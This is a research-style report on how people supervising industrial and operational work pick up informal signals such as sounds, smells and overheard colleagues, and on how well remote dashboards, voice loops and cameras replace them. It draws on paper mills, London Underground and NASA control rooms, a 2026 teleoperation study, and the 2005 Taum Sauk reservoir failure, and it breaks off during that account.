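# Informal situational awareness in supervision, and whether remote dashboards can preserve it

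## What informal signals are and what a dashboard shows

Informal situational awareness is what a worker understands about a job from signals nobody designed, such as the pitch of a pump, a smell of hot oil or a colleague who goes quiet. Someone who supervises the same job from a screen receives the measurements that an engineer chose to take and send. *Memories of a Dying Industry* (Krebs, 2017) records an example of each from Jim Patterson, a British paper-maker. Patterson was in the noisy machine house at Frogmore Mill in Hertfordshire when the mill manager walked in and told him that one particular bearing had failed, out of perhaps 200 on the machine. They inspected it under a strobe light and found that the manager was right. Patterson also described a crew who were starting up a new paper machine and had trained only on a computer. One night they watched a thin spot develop on their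 control screen. The cause was a ridge in the wire, the moving mesh on which the paper forms, and Patterson thought that anybody with a couple of years on a paper machine would have recognised it. The crew followed the manual and stayed in the control room until an experienced paper-maker came in with the day shift, shut the plant down and changed the mesh.

Patterson told both stories from memory, after a career spent largely on old machines, so they are weak evidence of how often screens fail their users. The manager was notoriously deaf, and Patterson guessed that he had felt the vibration. Sensors on the bearings of a big modern plant also measure vibration, so a screen can show that cue if somebody pays for the sensor. The other crew's screen showed the fault, but nobody in the room knew what it was.

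In this report, an informal signal is a sign of a problem that no one designed or installed as a warning. The vibration someone feels when walking past a machine is an informal signal, while an alarm triggered by the same vibration is a formal one. A dashboard is any screen that shows a remote supervisor selected measurements, video, alarms or summaries.

### Four kinds of informal signal

Equipment gives off sound, smell, heat and vibration as a by-product of running. At Frogmore the paper-makers listened to the vacuum boxes that suck water out of the wet paper, because the boxes grow louder when the pulp gets wetter. They ran a hand over the finished reel to feel for thin spots. They also watched the "dry line", the point on the mesh where the paper stops looking glossy. If that line moves forward, the paper may be heavier or the fibre may be holding more water. Patterson said these two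 changes look the same but sound different, so a camera over the mesh would show that the line had moved but not which change had moved it. Mariners have a similar feel for a vessel, which they call ship sense.

Much of this listening takes no effort. Krebs borrows a distinction between monitory listening, which detects that something is wrong, and diagnostic listening, which identifies what is wrong. When he was tired on night shifts, Patterson heard choirs and orchestras in the noise of the machine, and he knew from a break in the music that something had changed. He also read books at the dry end with a hand on the reel, which he could not have done while watching a screen.

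People also pick up signals from each other's talk, posture and hesitations. Martin's *Control Rooms* describes a London Underground control room where the announcer listened in on the controller's calls to drivers and prepared his announcements from them. Other signals are traces left in the workplace, such as a puddle under a pipe joint, an open door that should be shut, or a handwritten note taped to a valve. Traces last longer than a sound or a worried expression, so someone who was elsewhere when the trouble started can still find them.

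The remaining kind of signal is what people find because they are free to look where no sensor was placed. Steve Fuller, another of the Frogmore paper-makers, told Krebs that any small change in the noise meant going to trace it to its source. A person on foot can form a new suspicion and check it, while a fixed instrument covers the spot its installer chose. This may be the hardest kind of signal to send to a remote dashboard, since nobody can say beforehand what it consists of.

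Informal signals can be inaccurate. Paper-makers licked the paper to judge how it absorbed moisture, but Krebs is clear that such tests were rough and could not meet a customer's specification. They were useful because they were fast, while a mill could make 10 to 15 tons of waste before a proper test off the machine gave its result. Fuller estimated that training the senses took seven to ten years.

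### Measuring situation awareness

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. A paper-maker uses all three when he hears the vacuum get louder, infers that the pulp has become wetter, and expects trouble further down the machine unless he adjusts something.

Researchers commonly measure these levels with a freeze probe, in which they stop a simulation and ask the operator about its current state. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used this method in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Tristan Endsley, not Mica). They had 31 people work through a NASA simulation of cockpit tasks, which included taking over from a failing autopilot and switching pumps to keep two fuel tanks within limits. At unpredictable intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes,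 the simulation stopped, the display went blank, and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. Someone guessing would get about nine right. A perception question might be whether a given pump is on. A comprehension question might be whether a tank is filling or emptying, which requires knowing the combined effect of several pumps. A projection question might be whether the tank will fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

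The usual alternative is to ask operators to rate themselves. In the best-known scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, they rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had to spare and how well they understood the situation. The score is understanding plus spare attention minus demand. The technique is quick and does not interrupt the work, but it measures something close to confidence, because operators who missed a cue do not know they missed it.

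Freeze probes avoid that problem, but a probe about displayed values cannot detect the loss of a cue that was never displayed. Suppose one supervisor stands beside a pump and can smell its seal burning, while another reads the pump's flow and pressure in a different building. If every question is about flow and pressure and how they are likely to change, both supervisors can score 18 out of 18. The remote supervisor may even do better, having had only the numbers to look at.

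Smith and colleagues drew their bank of 91 questions from an analysis of the simulated task. This was reasonable because a simulated cockpit on a screen has no physical cues such as the smell of a burning seal. They also criticise earlier studies that used awareness of one pre-defined hazard to measure awareness in general, because an operator may lose track of everything else. The same objection applies to tests that cover only what a display shows. A better test would ask about the plant itself ("is this pump about to fail?"), or stage a fault with its smell and noise and time how long each person takes to act. Even then, experimenters could stage only the cues they had thought of.

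Awareness is harder to measure outside a simulator, because nobody can freeze a working refinery to ask questions. Smith and colleagues tried to predict the probe scores from brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat and other bodily signals. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, their models scored 0.36 for total awareness and 0.00 for comprehension.

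### Zuboff's pulp mills

The classic account of people moving from plant to screen is *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) by Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard Business School. Her fieldwork included three pulp mills where computer control had moved operators from the plant floor to a control room. The change was drastic even though the control room was on the same site.

Before computerization, operators judged the pulp by feeling it, smelling it and looking at it, but afterwards they had to work from numbers. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* collects Zuboff's evidence on how workers experienced this change. Workers reported that they could no longer see or touch their work, and Zuboff found a "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One operator said the biggest problem was the question "What does that number actually mean?"

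Instead, they had to learn what she called intellective skill, a combination of abstraction, explicit inference and step-by-step reasoning about symbols. They first had to connect each symbol to the thing it represented. Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), a critical review of the book, repeats an engineer's remark that a dash on the screen has to call to mind a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Operators also made do with closed-circuit television of the floors they used to walk. Once they trusted the connection, many used the data to see trends and underlying causes that they could not have seen from any single spot on the floor. At one mill they replaced old guesses about process costs with hard figures. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, points out that the work was also cleaner and safer. But it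 describes operators who had learned to rely on the computer completely and could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens.

So Zuboff found both too little and too much trust in the screen. Her book doesn't show how common either was, because it is based on interviews and observation, with no count of missed faults before and after the change. Burton-Jones, who went through 186 journal articles citing the book, thought it remarkable that nobody had tested such a celebrated theory.

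Krebs adds a case that fits her account well. In January 1985, Steve Fuller went to South Africa to help start up a huge newsprint machine with all the latest controls. He had watched its construction and knew where nearly every pump and motor was. He enjoyed the new displays and found that they extended what he already knew through his senses. The computer-trained crew in Patterson's story also had displays, but they lacked a mental picture of the machine to relate them to.

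### Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem

Zuboff's operators had moved into supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated system and intervening occasionally instead of operating it continuously. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described what is wrong with this as a job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, ran no experiment for the five-page paper and based her argument on other people's studies of process plants and flight decks.

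Bainbridge starts from the premise that a designer who distrusts the operator automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, which tends to be the hard part. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that decay without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. Taking over also requires a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who steps in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

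Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Plants therefore install alarms, but she asks who will notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some years later, managers at the most advanced mill Zuboff studied told operators who had lost concentration to write out logs.

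Human factors researchers now call this pattern the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only monitor automation lose awareness and skill, so they are slower to diagnose a fault and take over. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors would not solve this, because they would not know what they were looking at or for. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on simulators, though she cautioned that no one can simulate an unknown fault.

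The out-of-the-loop problem and the loss of informal signals often occur together and are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A person who drives a vehicle by remote control from another city is fully in the loop but can't smell anything around the vehicle. A worker who minds a fully automatic press can hear every knock but may have forgotten how to run the press by hand. Restoring informal signals would not help the press worker, who already has them, and more practice at the controls would not let the remote driver smell the vehicle's surroundings.

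### Three ways to lose a signal

A signal can fail to reach a remote supervisor because no sensor detected it. The plant may have no instrument for detecting a smell, the microphone may be in another room, or a puddle may be outside the camera's view.

An instrument may also pick up a signal that the system then filters or averages away. Suppose a bearing normally vibrates at 5 millimetres per second but knocks at 30 for three seconds in every minute. A chart of one-minute averages will show a steady 6.25, and an alarm set at 10 will stay silent, while anybody standing nearby will hear the knocking every minute. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it. If a tank springs a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further to hold the level, and the screen shows a normal level until the valve can't open any further. She advised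 that automatic systems should also monitor the variables for unusual movement, and that they should fail obviously.

The signal can also arrive intact without the viewer understanding it, as happened with the thin spot on the start-up crew's screen. A year or two beside a paper machine might have helped the crew, as might a display that pointed to the mesh, but more sensors would not have.

Because the remedies differ so much, it matters which of these happened in a given failure, and accident reports do not always make that clear. Whether a dashboard can preserve informal awareness therefore has to be checked case by case. This means finding out which signals people lost when they moved away from the work, which of those were replaced, and whether remote staff with the replacements noticed trouble as early, and understood it as well, as someone on site would have. A fair comparison also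 has to include the faults that only the instruments could reveal.

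## Overhearing colleagues in control rooms, and what distance does to it

In a control room the equipment may be miles away, so many of the informal signals come from colleagues. A controller who raises his voice on the telephone, mutters a number or stares at one part of a diagram gives people nearby a clue about what is going on. Unlike a failing pump, which makes the same noise whoever is listening, colleagues can adjust what they say and do so that a neighbour will notice.

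Sociologists began filming and describing this kind of teamwork in the late 1980s. Interest in their work grew as new computer systems failed in workplaces that had managed on paper. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000), in *Technology and social interaction*, cite the London Ambulance Service, where computer-aided dispatch caused chaos until staff went back to paper. The official inquiry called managers "misguided or naive" for believing that a computer system could change working practices by itself.

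### A line control room on the London Underground

In *Collaboration and control* (1992), Heath and Luff studied the rooms from which London Underground staff ran individual lines. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, which summarizes a paper they gave on the same study a year earlier, describes the Bakerloo line's room. The researchers recorded sound and video there, watched the staff and interviewed them. Two controllers, a divisional information assistant and a trainee assistant sat two to a desk. The controllers ran the train service, and the information assistant, whom Martin calls the announcer, told passengers what to expect.

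The controller and the assistant sat side by side. Each had monitors showing the platform cameras and train information, and both faced the fixed line diagram, a long strip of lights that showed where every train was. They worked from the same paper timetable. The controller's main job was to manage the gaps between trains so that the service stayed close to that timetable. When something went badly wrong, he rearranged the service and marked the temporary changes on the paper. Everyone else needed to know quickly, because a colleague who kept working to the old plan could make the disruption worse.

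Suppose a train is running late, and the controller calls the driver of the train ahead and asks him to wait two minutes so that the gap between them doesn't grow. The assistant, sitting next to the controller, hears the call, then checks the diagram to see which platform the waiting train is at and the cameras to see how many people are there. The assistant can start an announcement almost as soon as the controller puts the phone down, without being asked. Passengers therefore hear about the change sooner than they would if the controller had to finish his calls and then explain it to the assistant.

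Heath and Luff used the term "surreptitious monitoring" for the way colleagues followed each other's work while appearing busy with their own. AcaWiki's summary emphasizes how little they intruded on each other. This helps in a crisis, when the controller has the most information to pass on and the least time to do it.

The controller also helped, according to Martin, by wording his calls to drivers so that the assistant could use them, emphasizing some of his actions, or looking pointedly at the diagram. When he reworked the timetable, he muttered the numbers to himself, which let the assistant follow his reasoning and prepare for the change before he had settled on it. Heath and Luff explained this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that a speaker can shape a remark for other people within earshot as well as for its main recipient, such as the driver on the phone. *Configuring Awareness*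 (Heath, Svensson and colleagues, 2002) later described similar habits in other workplaces, where people arrange their actions so that others unobtrusively notice something they might have missed.

A muttered number is an informal signal that depends on the speaker as well as the listener. A desk microphone could carry a controller's muttering to another building, but he might stop, or mutter less usefully, if he didn't know who was listening.

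In one recorded episode from the Bakerloo line room, a crisis was developing on the line while the controller was on the telephone and paying no attention to it. The assistant noticed but did not interrupt the call, because running the trains was the controller's responsibility and staff usually avoided correcting each other openly. Instead, the assistant looked rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor to try to make the controller look too. AcaWiki's account does not record whether this worked.

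Even without an outcome, the episode suggests what such a signal needs. The controller was listening to the call, so the assistant used a visual signal. The controller had to be able to see the assistant, and both had to be able to see the diagram, or the direction of the glance would have meant nothing. If the assistant had been in another building, the assistant would have had to either interrupt the call or send a message that the controller might not read until the call ended.

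The two also needed a shared memory of the shift. Heath and Luff argued that seeing the same displays was not enough to make sense of a colleague's hints, and that staff also relied on the "natural history of the day", meaning the earlier disruptions and the changes made in response. Someone who had just walked in could see the assistant's glances but not know what they were about.

Heath and Luff therefore predicted that staff would be less aware of each other if everyone in the room had their own display, because colleagues would learn much less from a glance at someone else's private screen. They also suggested an electronic timetable on which the controller would write with an electronic pen, so that everyone using the timetable would get his changes at once. This would help staff in other rooms who had to wait for news of a decision, but they still wouldn't hear the muttering that let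 the assistant know a change was coming.

Air traffic controllers also made their work visible through the paper strips Martin describes, which held the details of each flight. Controllers wrote every change on the strip, so a colleague could see at a glance what had changed and who had decided it. They also pushed a problem strip out of line to draw attention to it. A group at Lancaster University produced prototypes of digital equivalents meant to keep these functions, but the work did not lead to a new air traffic control system.

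Studies of this kind are good evidence that staff use overheard talk and glances, and of how they do it, but much weaker evidence of how much safety or punctuality depends on it. Nobody moved the Bakerloo line assistant to another room for a month to see whether more announcements were late. Overhearing can also spread a mistake as easily as a warning. In 2010, for example, a team sitting together in the pipeline company Enbridge's control room in Edmonton agreed on a wrong explanation.

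### Watching a station through cameras

Some Underground staff already supervised stations mostly out of their direct sight, watching them on closed-circuit television from operations rooms. Luff and Heath (1999), in *Surveying the Scene*, found that these staff surveyed the stations actively, unlike the passive monitors that Bainbridge worried about. Luff, Heath and Jirotka (2000), in *Surveying the scene*, a journal article on the same theme, analyse how staff made sense of the people and events on their screens and how they got colleagues to act on what they saw.

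In the 1990s, many software developers were building tools to give workers "awareness" of distant colleagues, for example by leaving a video link open. Luff and colleagues wrote their article partly in response, using the operations room to question that idea of awareness. Actively surveying a station is skilled work, and an open video link supplies only the pictures, so two people watching the same wall of screens can come away with different amounts of awareness.

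A set of cameras restores some of the freedom to look around that people have on site, but only in the areas the cameras cover. A supervisor who notices something odd in one picture can check the next platform or ask a colleague to go and look. Actively surveying the pictures might also ease the vigilance problem, because it gives the supervisor something to do besides wait, but a description of how people work can't establish how often they miss incidents.

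### NASA's voice loops

The Bakerloo line staff could overhear each other because they shared a room, but NASA's space shuttle controllers worked in several rooms in Houston and had to arrange a way to overhear each other. They used voice loops, which are audio channels that stay open throughout a mission and carry whatever is said to everyone listening. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) is based on more than 130 hours of observation, during parts of four real missions and 27 full-scale simulations, and on interviews with controllers during quiet periods.

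The loops followed the structure of the organisation. A flight director was in charge of the mission. About sixteen controllers sat in the "front room" with the flight director, and each of them looked after one part of the shuttle, such as its electrical or mechanical systems. Each also had a team of specialists in a "back room", who watched more detailed data. There were four main kinds of loop:

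- The Flight Director loop connected the flight director with the front-room controllers. Everyone listened to it all the time, so people used it only for important matters and kept them short.
- The Air-to-Ground loop connected mission control with the astronauts. Everyone listened to this one too, but only one controller, known as CAPCOM, had permission to speak to the crew.
- Each front-room controller had a Front-to-Back loop for talking to the specialists in the back room. The talk there was longer, more technical and less formal.
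- Conference loops connected controllers whose systems affected each other. They stayed silent until a problem came up that those controllers had to solve together.

A controller typically listened to at least four voice loops at once, out of a much larger number (164 on the STS-76 mission). Any controller could listen to any loop without asking and without the speakers knowing, but protocol allowed each to talk on only some of them. The equipment let controllers talk on only one loop at a time, by pressing a button or a foot pedal.

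Patterson and colleagues transcribed two minutes of what one back-room mechanical specialist heard while STS-76 was climbing towards orbit. The specialist noticed that the quantity of hydraulic fluid was falling unexpectedly and told his supervisor, the mechanical systems controller in the front room, over the Front-to-Back loop. They agreed that it was a leak. Each calculated the rate separately, then they compared figures and settled on roughly 0.3 to 0.6% a minute.

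The mechanical systems controller then reported the leak, without the details, on the Flight Director loop, where all of mission control heard it. The controllers also knew that a leak of 1% a minute would force them to abort the ascent, so they could tell without being told that the plan would not change for the moment. The flight director guessed the mechanical team's next recommendation, which was to have the astronauts close an isolation valve after the main engines had shut down.

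Two other conversations were going on during those two minutes. On the Air-to-Ground loop, CAPCOM relayed routine commands and an astronaut read them back, which let the controllers time their own tasks. The controller for the main engines had good news, and many colleagues were listening for it because engine sensors had caused trouble on the previous mission. He waited for a pause in the discussion of the leak, then gave his report, and the others could stop worrying about the engines.

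After the announcement, many controllers who had nothing to do with hydraulics started listening to the mechanical team's Front-to-Back loop. The mechanical systems controller first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, and the flight director then asked how a shorter mission would affect every other system. The controllers who had been listening had a head start on their answers. The Bakerloo line assistant got a similar head start from the controller's muttering, but these controllers were not in the same room as the people they overheard.

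Overhearing also helped controllers work out whose problem they were looking at. In one simulation, a mechanical systems controller saw an abrupt change in her data. She asked her back-room staff what could have caused it and warned a colleague on a conference loop. Meanwhile, she listened to the Air-to-Ground loop for any sign that the astronauts had noticed something, and to the Flight Director loop in case other controllers had strange readings too. Eventually she heard the electrical controller report the failure of an electrical bus, a line that supplies power to several systems. That explained her readings, which were correct but could not have shown her the cause.

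### Why four conversations at once are bearable

A newcomer listening to four conversations at once would probably be lost. Patterson and colleagues quote an earlier study of aircraft carriers, by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in which the chatter at first made little sense to outsiders. Experienced crew listened for anything that didn't match their expectations instead of following every word. Similarly, a controller who knows what the astronauts should be saying at a given point in the ascent can leave the Air-to-Ground loop in the background until someone says something unexpected.

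The arrangement of the loops sorts much of what controllers hear. A controller can follow the whole mission on the Flight Director loop, where colleagues give conclusions, and turn to a Front-to-Back loop only when the details matter. Each loop has its own volume control, so controllers can turn up the urgent one and turn down the rest. They can also save a set of loops in advance and change it during the mission. Listening leaves their eyes free for the telemetry.

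NASA used a standard set of loops, so the right conference loop already existed when a foreseeable failure occurred. With a single shared channel, people would have had to queue to speak, and everyone would have had to listen to every technical discussion. If controllers could have created any loop they liked, they would have had to decide during an emergency who belonged on it, and speakers could not have been sure who was likely to be listening.

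Listening in also reduced interruptions. Before contacting a colleague, a controller would often listen to that colleague's Front-to-Back loop to judge how busy the team was. If he guessed wrong, the colleague could answer "Standby" and carry on. The amount of talk on the channels NASA had installed could also warn of trouble, though nobody had designed it to. Because the shuttle's systems depended on each other, a serious fault made several teams talk more at once, so a controller could hear a problem spreading before anyone had described it.

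In some ways the loops worked better than sharing a room. CAPCOM sat next to the flight director, but the two mostly talked over the Flight Director loop so that the others could hear. Controllers who were not assigned to STS-76 could have watched their colleagues from the observation deck during the launch, but they chose to listen to the loops in an empty room. They told the researchers that they learned more that way.

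Patterson and colleagues also compare the loops with an imaginary system in which any controller could open any other controller's data screens. That system would be easy to build and would transmit far more information. But the mechanical systems controller would have had to look through electrical data outside her expertise and work out for herself that a bus had failed, whereas on the loop she heard the electrical controller's conclusion. Like the imaginary system, many dashboards give the remote supervisor the readings that someone on site has, but not that person's interpretation of them.

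An audio channel does not carry posture or glances. The Bakerloo line assistant's silent hint would have been impossible over one, and a colleague in the back room would have had to say something. Mission control had rules that made speaking up easier, including a rarely used call of "Break! Break!" that let anyone interrupt the Flight Director loop with critical information. A formal procedure like this may work for an emergency, but it seems less suited to a vague suspicion that a colleague has overlooked something, which people tend to convey with a look.

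Hard faults could still take days to diagnose, even though the loops let several rooms work on a problem together and let anyone who heard a misunderstanding correct it. On the STS-62 mission, the pressure in a fuel pump rose higher than expected, and five attempts to deal with it gave unexpected and contradictory results. Over several days the teams came up with nineteen possible explanations before choosing a harmless one, that water in the fuel line had frozen and thawed.

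The study takes the success of voice loops as given and tries to explain it. The main evidence for that success is that experienced controllers relied on the loops. There was no mission control without loops for comparison, and no count of the problems that listeners missed. NASA paid for the research, and two of its staff co-wrote an earlier conference version, Watts, Woods and colleagues (1996), *Voice Loops as Cooperative Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*. Still, the observation that controllers kept listening and acted on what they heard does not depend on anyone's opinion of the system.

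The loops also work only for people who are listening when something happens. *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson and Woods, 2001) examines what happens when an organisation saves money by keeping fewer people on duty and calling in specialists if trouble starts. The specialists have to catch up quickly while the situation is getting worse. They can join every loop as soon as they arrive, but they have missed the conversations that would help them make sense of what they hear.

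### Operators together and apart: a 2026 experiment

*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) compared the same people doing the same job together and apart, which neither the Underground studies nor the NASA study did. In this small study, 16 students, ranging from undergraduates to PhD students, worked in pairs. Most had some experience with robots. Each pair used two simulated robots to deal with an emergency in a computer model of the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant in Austria.

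The researchers designed the robots so that neither operator could finish alone. One operator used a joystick to fly a drone, which had a radiation sensor but no arm and had to stay near the ground robot to keep its radio link. The other used a keyboard to drive the ground robot, which had an arm but no radiation sensor and only a narrow view ahead. The drone operator had to find the radiation source, whose position changed between sessions, and the ground robot then had to turn a valve to shut it off. After that, the pair went to find a rescue dummy and bring it back to the starting point, with the drone as a guide.

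Every pair did the mission in three conditions, in random order. In the first, the operators sat together and shared a display with the views from both robots and from three fixed cameras in the plant. In the second, they had the same display but were apart. In the third, they sat together again, but each could see only the camera feed from their own robot and could not see their partner's screen. The same computer ran the simulation in all three conditions so that differences in computing or delay would not affect the results. The researchers measured situation awareness with freeze probes and workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means the work felt harder.

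| Average result | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the mission | 292.8 s | 351.6 s | 385.1 s |
| Collisions per mission | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay when one operator hands over to the other | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Freeze-probe accuracy | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
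| Trust | 5.90 | 4.88 | 5.74 |
| Sense of the partner's presence | 6.09 | 3.96 | 6.03 |
| Mutual awareness | 5.96 | 5.46 | 3.53 |
| Mutual understanding | 5.81 | 5.51 | 4.19 |

The first two columns isolate the effect of sharing a room, because the display was the same in both. Pairs who were apart took 20% longer, had about three times as many collisions and answered fewer of the probe questions correctly. They also talked more, partly because their missions lasted longer, but they also spoke more words per minute, about 43 against 32 for the pairs who sat together. They asked for clarification more often and used more words to confirm things. All these differences were statistically significant.

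Kenan and colleagues explain this with grounding theory, which describes how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. People in the same room can do much of this through gaze, gesture and shared attention, while people who are apart have to put it into words. The word counts and the Underground recordings fit this explanation, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the paper gives no count of glances or gestures. The paper also does not describe the audio link between the separated operators, and a poor link would also have made them repeat themselves and lose time.

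The first and third columns show the effect of the display. Pairs who sat together with separate displays took 32% longer than pairs who sat together with a shared one, and their freeze-probe accuracy was almost 22 points lower. On average, they were also slower and less accurate than the pairs who were apart. They talked the most of all the pairs. Each operator knew half of what was going on and had to describe it to the other.

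Heath and Luff's prediction that private displays would make people in a room less aware of each other looks right in this case, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of privacy, because the private displays also showed less than the shared one. An operator who could not see the partner's camera view would do badly on any probe question about it, however well the two worked together. A proper test would give each operator a private screen with all the views on the shared display.

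The questionnaires suggest that sharing a room and sharing a display help in different ways. Taking away the room raised workload by almost 20 points and lowered trust and the sense of the partner's presence, while taking away the shared display had no significant effect on any of these. Skin conductance, heart rate and blinking followed the same pattern as workload. Mutual awareness and mutual understanding, however, fell sharply without the shared display and only a little without the room. The small fall in mutual awareness was not statistically significant, but with only 16 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

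A team that has to split up would be wise to keep a shared display. The experiment suggests that its members would then keep much of their awareness of each other, though they would probably find the work harder and make more mistakes. Sitting in the same room does not make up for being unable to see what the other person sees.

The study had no fourth condition with the operators apart and using separate displays, so nobody can tell whether the two losses simply add up or whether losing both is worse than the sum. The researchers also compared each of the other conditions only with the first, so the ranking of second and third place is less certain than it looks in the table. The two are nearly equal on collisions.

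Operators with more spatial or gaming skill had fewer collisions, but their missions were not significantly shorter and they did not rate the work as significantly easier. Kenan and colleagues conclude that training can help operators control their own robots but cannot fully make up for poor shared awareness.

The experiment used only eight pairs of students, which is a small basis for advice to a nuclear site. The robots were simulated, and operators turned the valve or grasped the dummy with a single click. The missions took five or six minutes, after a short tutorial. That was too little time to build up anything like the Bakerloo line's history of the day, so the experiment may understate what long-standing colleagues gain from sharing a room. It may also overstate what they lose when separated. NASA's controllers had years of practice at working by voice alone, with channels and rules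 for doing so, while these students had to improvise. The paper's finding on displays is consistent with a 2013 study it cites, in which Lowry, Roberts and Romano found that a shared interface helped teams looking for errors to coordinate without talking.

In this experiment, "together" means that the two operators were with each other. Both were remote from the robots in every condition, and even the best pairs had only camera pictures and a few readings, such as battery level and radiation. They could not have heard a grinding wheel or smelled hot wiring. The experiment therefore shows that pairs lost 20% by being apart from each other, but it doesn't measure what operators lose by being away from the machine.

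## The Taum Sauk reservoir failure of 2005

The operators of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri could not see the reservoir they were filling. They worked at the Osage plant, at a dam on the Lake of the Ozarks, and took instructions from a dispatcher in St. Louis. Early on 14 December 2005 they pumped water over the top of the reservoir's wall while their screens showed the water level more than three feet below the wall's lowest point. The wall gave way, and the reservoir emptied down the mountainside in about 25 minutes.

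Taum Sauk stores energy by lifting water at night, when the grid has power to spare. Two pumps move the water from a lower reservoir to an upper one on top of Proffit Mountain, about 800 feet higher. During the day, it runs back down through the same machines and generates electricity. The upper reservoir was a ring of rockfill more than a mile around, with a ten-foot concrete wall on top. It had no spillway. No river flows into it, so the designers relied on automatic controls to stop the pumps before it overflowed.

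Rogers and Watkins, in *Overview of the Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Power Plant Upper Reservoir Failure*, describe Taum Sauk as the first hydroelectric plant to run remotely with nobody on site. By 2005, staff were on duty from 7:00 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. and the superintendent lived at the site, according to *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by an investigation team from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the dam. But pumping usually finished between 5:00 and 6:30 a.m., so the reservoir tended to reach its highest level before anyone came to work.

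### How the sensors came to read too low

The plant measured the water level with pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir, inside plastic pipes that ran down the inner slope. A computer calculated the depth of water above each sensor from the pressure and added it to the sensor's elevation, 1,500 feet above sea level. If a sensor moved up by a foot, it would have a foot less water above it, and the computer would display a plausible level that was a foot too low.

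AmerenUE, the utility that owned the plant, installed these sensors in autumn 2004, while contractors were lining the leaky reservoir with plastic. To avoid making holes in the liner, they tied the pipes to two steel cables instead of bolting them to the concrete. RIZZO's *Operation and Control at Taum Sauk*, part of an engineering firm's investigation for AmerenUE, explains how the pipes came loose. The installers did not lock the turnbuckles, which are threaded couplings for adjusting tension, and less than an inch of thread held some of them. Moving water shook the turnbuckles until they unscrewed, then pushed the pipes sideways. The sensors hung on cables from the top of the wall, so each sideways bow in the pipes pulled the sensors further up the slope.

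The same project accidentally halved the safety margin. Staff had previously read the water level from a gauge on the wall. The wall had sunk by about a foot since its construction and the gauge had sunk with it, so when the gauge read 1,596 feet, the water was really at 1,595. The gauge still showed correctly how close the water was to the top of the wall. The new instruments measured true elevation, but staff kept filling to 1,596, which reduced the gap between the water and the lowest part of the wall from two feet to one.

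### September and December

On Sunday 25 September 2005, the remains of Hurricane Rita were passing over Missouri. Workers were not normally on site on Sundays, but some visited that day. One of them, Ronald Robbs, went up to the reservoir in mid-morning and saw waves coming over the northwest side. An internal e-mail later compared the sight to Niagara Falls.

Rogers and Watkins write that the staff shut down the pumps, but according to FERC's log, the last pump had already stopped at 9:03. Robbs went to the plant, phoned the Osage operator and told him to start the generators, which would draw the water down. The operator checked with the plant superintendent, Richard Cooper, and the first generator started at 11:03. The remote reading was 1,596.0 feet both when pumping ended and two hours later. That was the normal full level, so the operator had no reason to act until Robbs phoned.

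On 14 December nobody was at the reservoir. One pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 in the morning. At 5:15 the Osage operator stopped the other by hand, because St. Louis had asked him to stop just short of the automatic limit. The display showed 1,593.7 feet. According to Rogers and Watkins, the overflow began on the northwest side at about 5:09 and the wall collapsed at 5:15. Only waves had gone over the wall in September, but this time water poured over steadily and washed out the loose rock that held it up.

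The remote operators were also slow to recognise that the reservoir was emptying. The displayed level fell by more than 80 feet between 5:16 and 5:35. At 5:38 the Osage operator logged that several readings were not normal, and at 5:40 he called Cooper. A minute later, the county's emergency dispatcher took a call about water on the highway. AmerenUE had scheduled its annual emergency drill for that day, and the dispatcher asked the sheriff whether the call was part of it. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent and swept his family away. They all survived, though the three children spent weeks in hospital.

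### The arithmetic of the water level

| | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Displayed level when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic stop for the last pump, from October | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest panel of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Wall in the section that failed (two panels) | 1,597.4 and 1,597.5 |
| Lower backup probe | 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 |
| Likely highest true level | 1,597.7 at most |
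| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1,598.0 |

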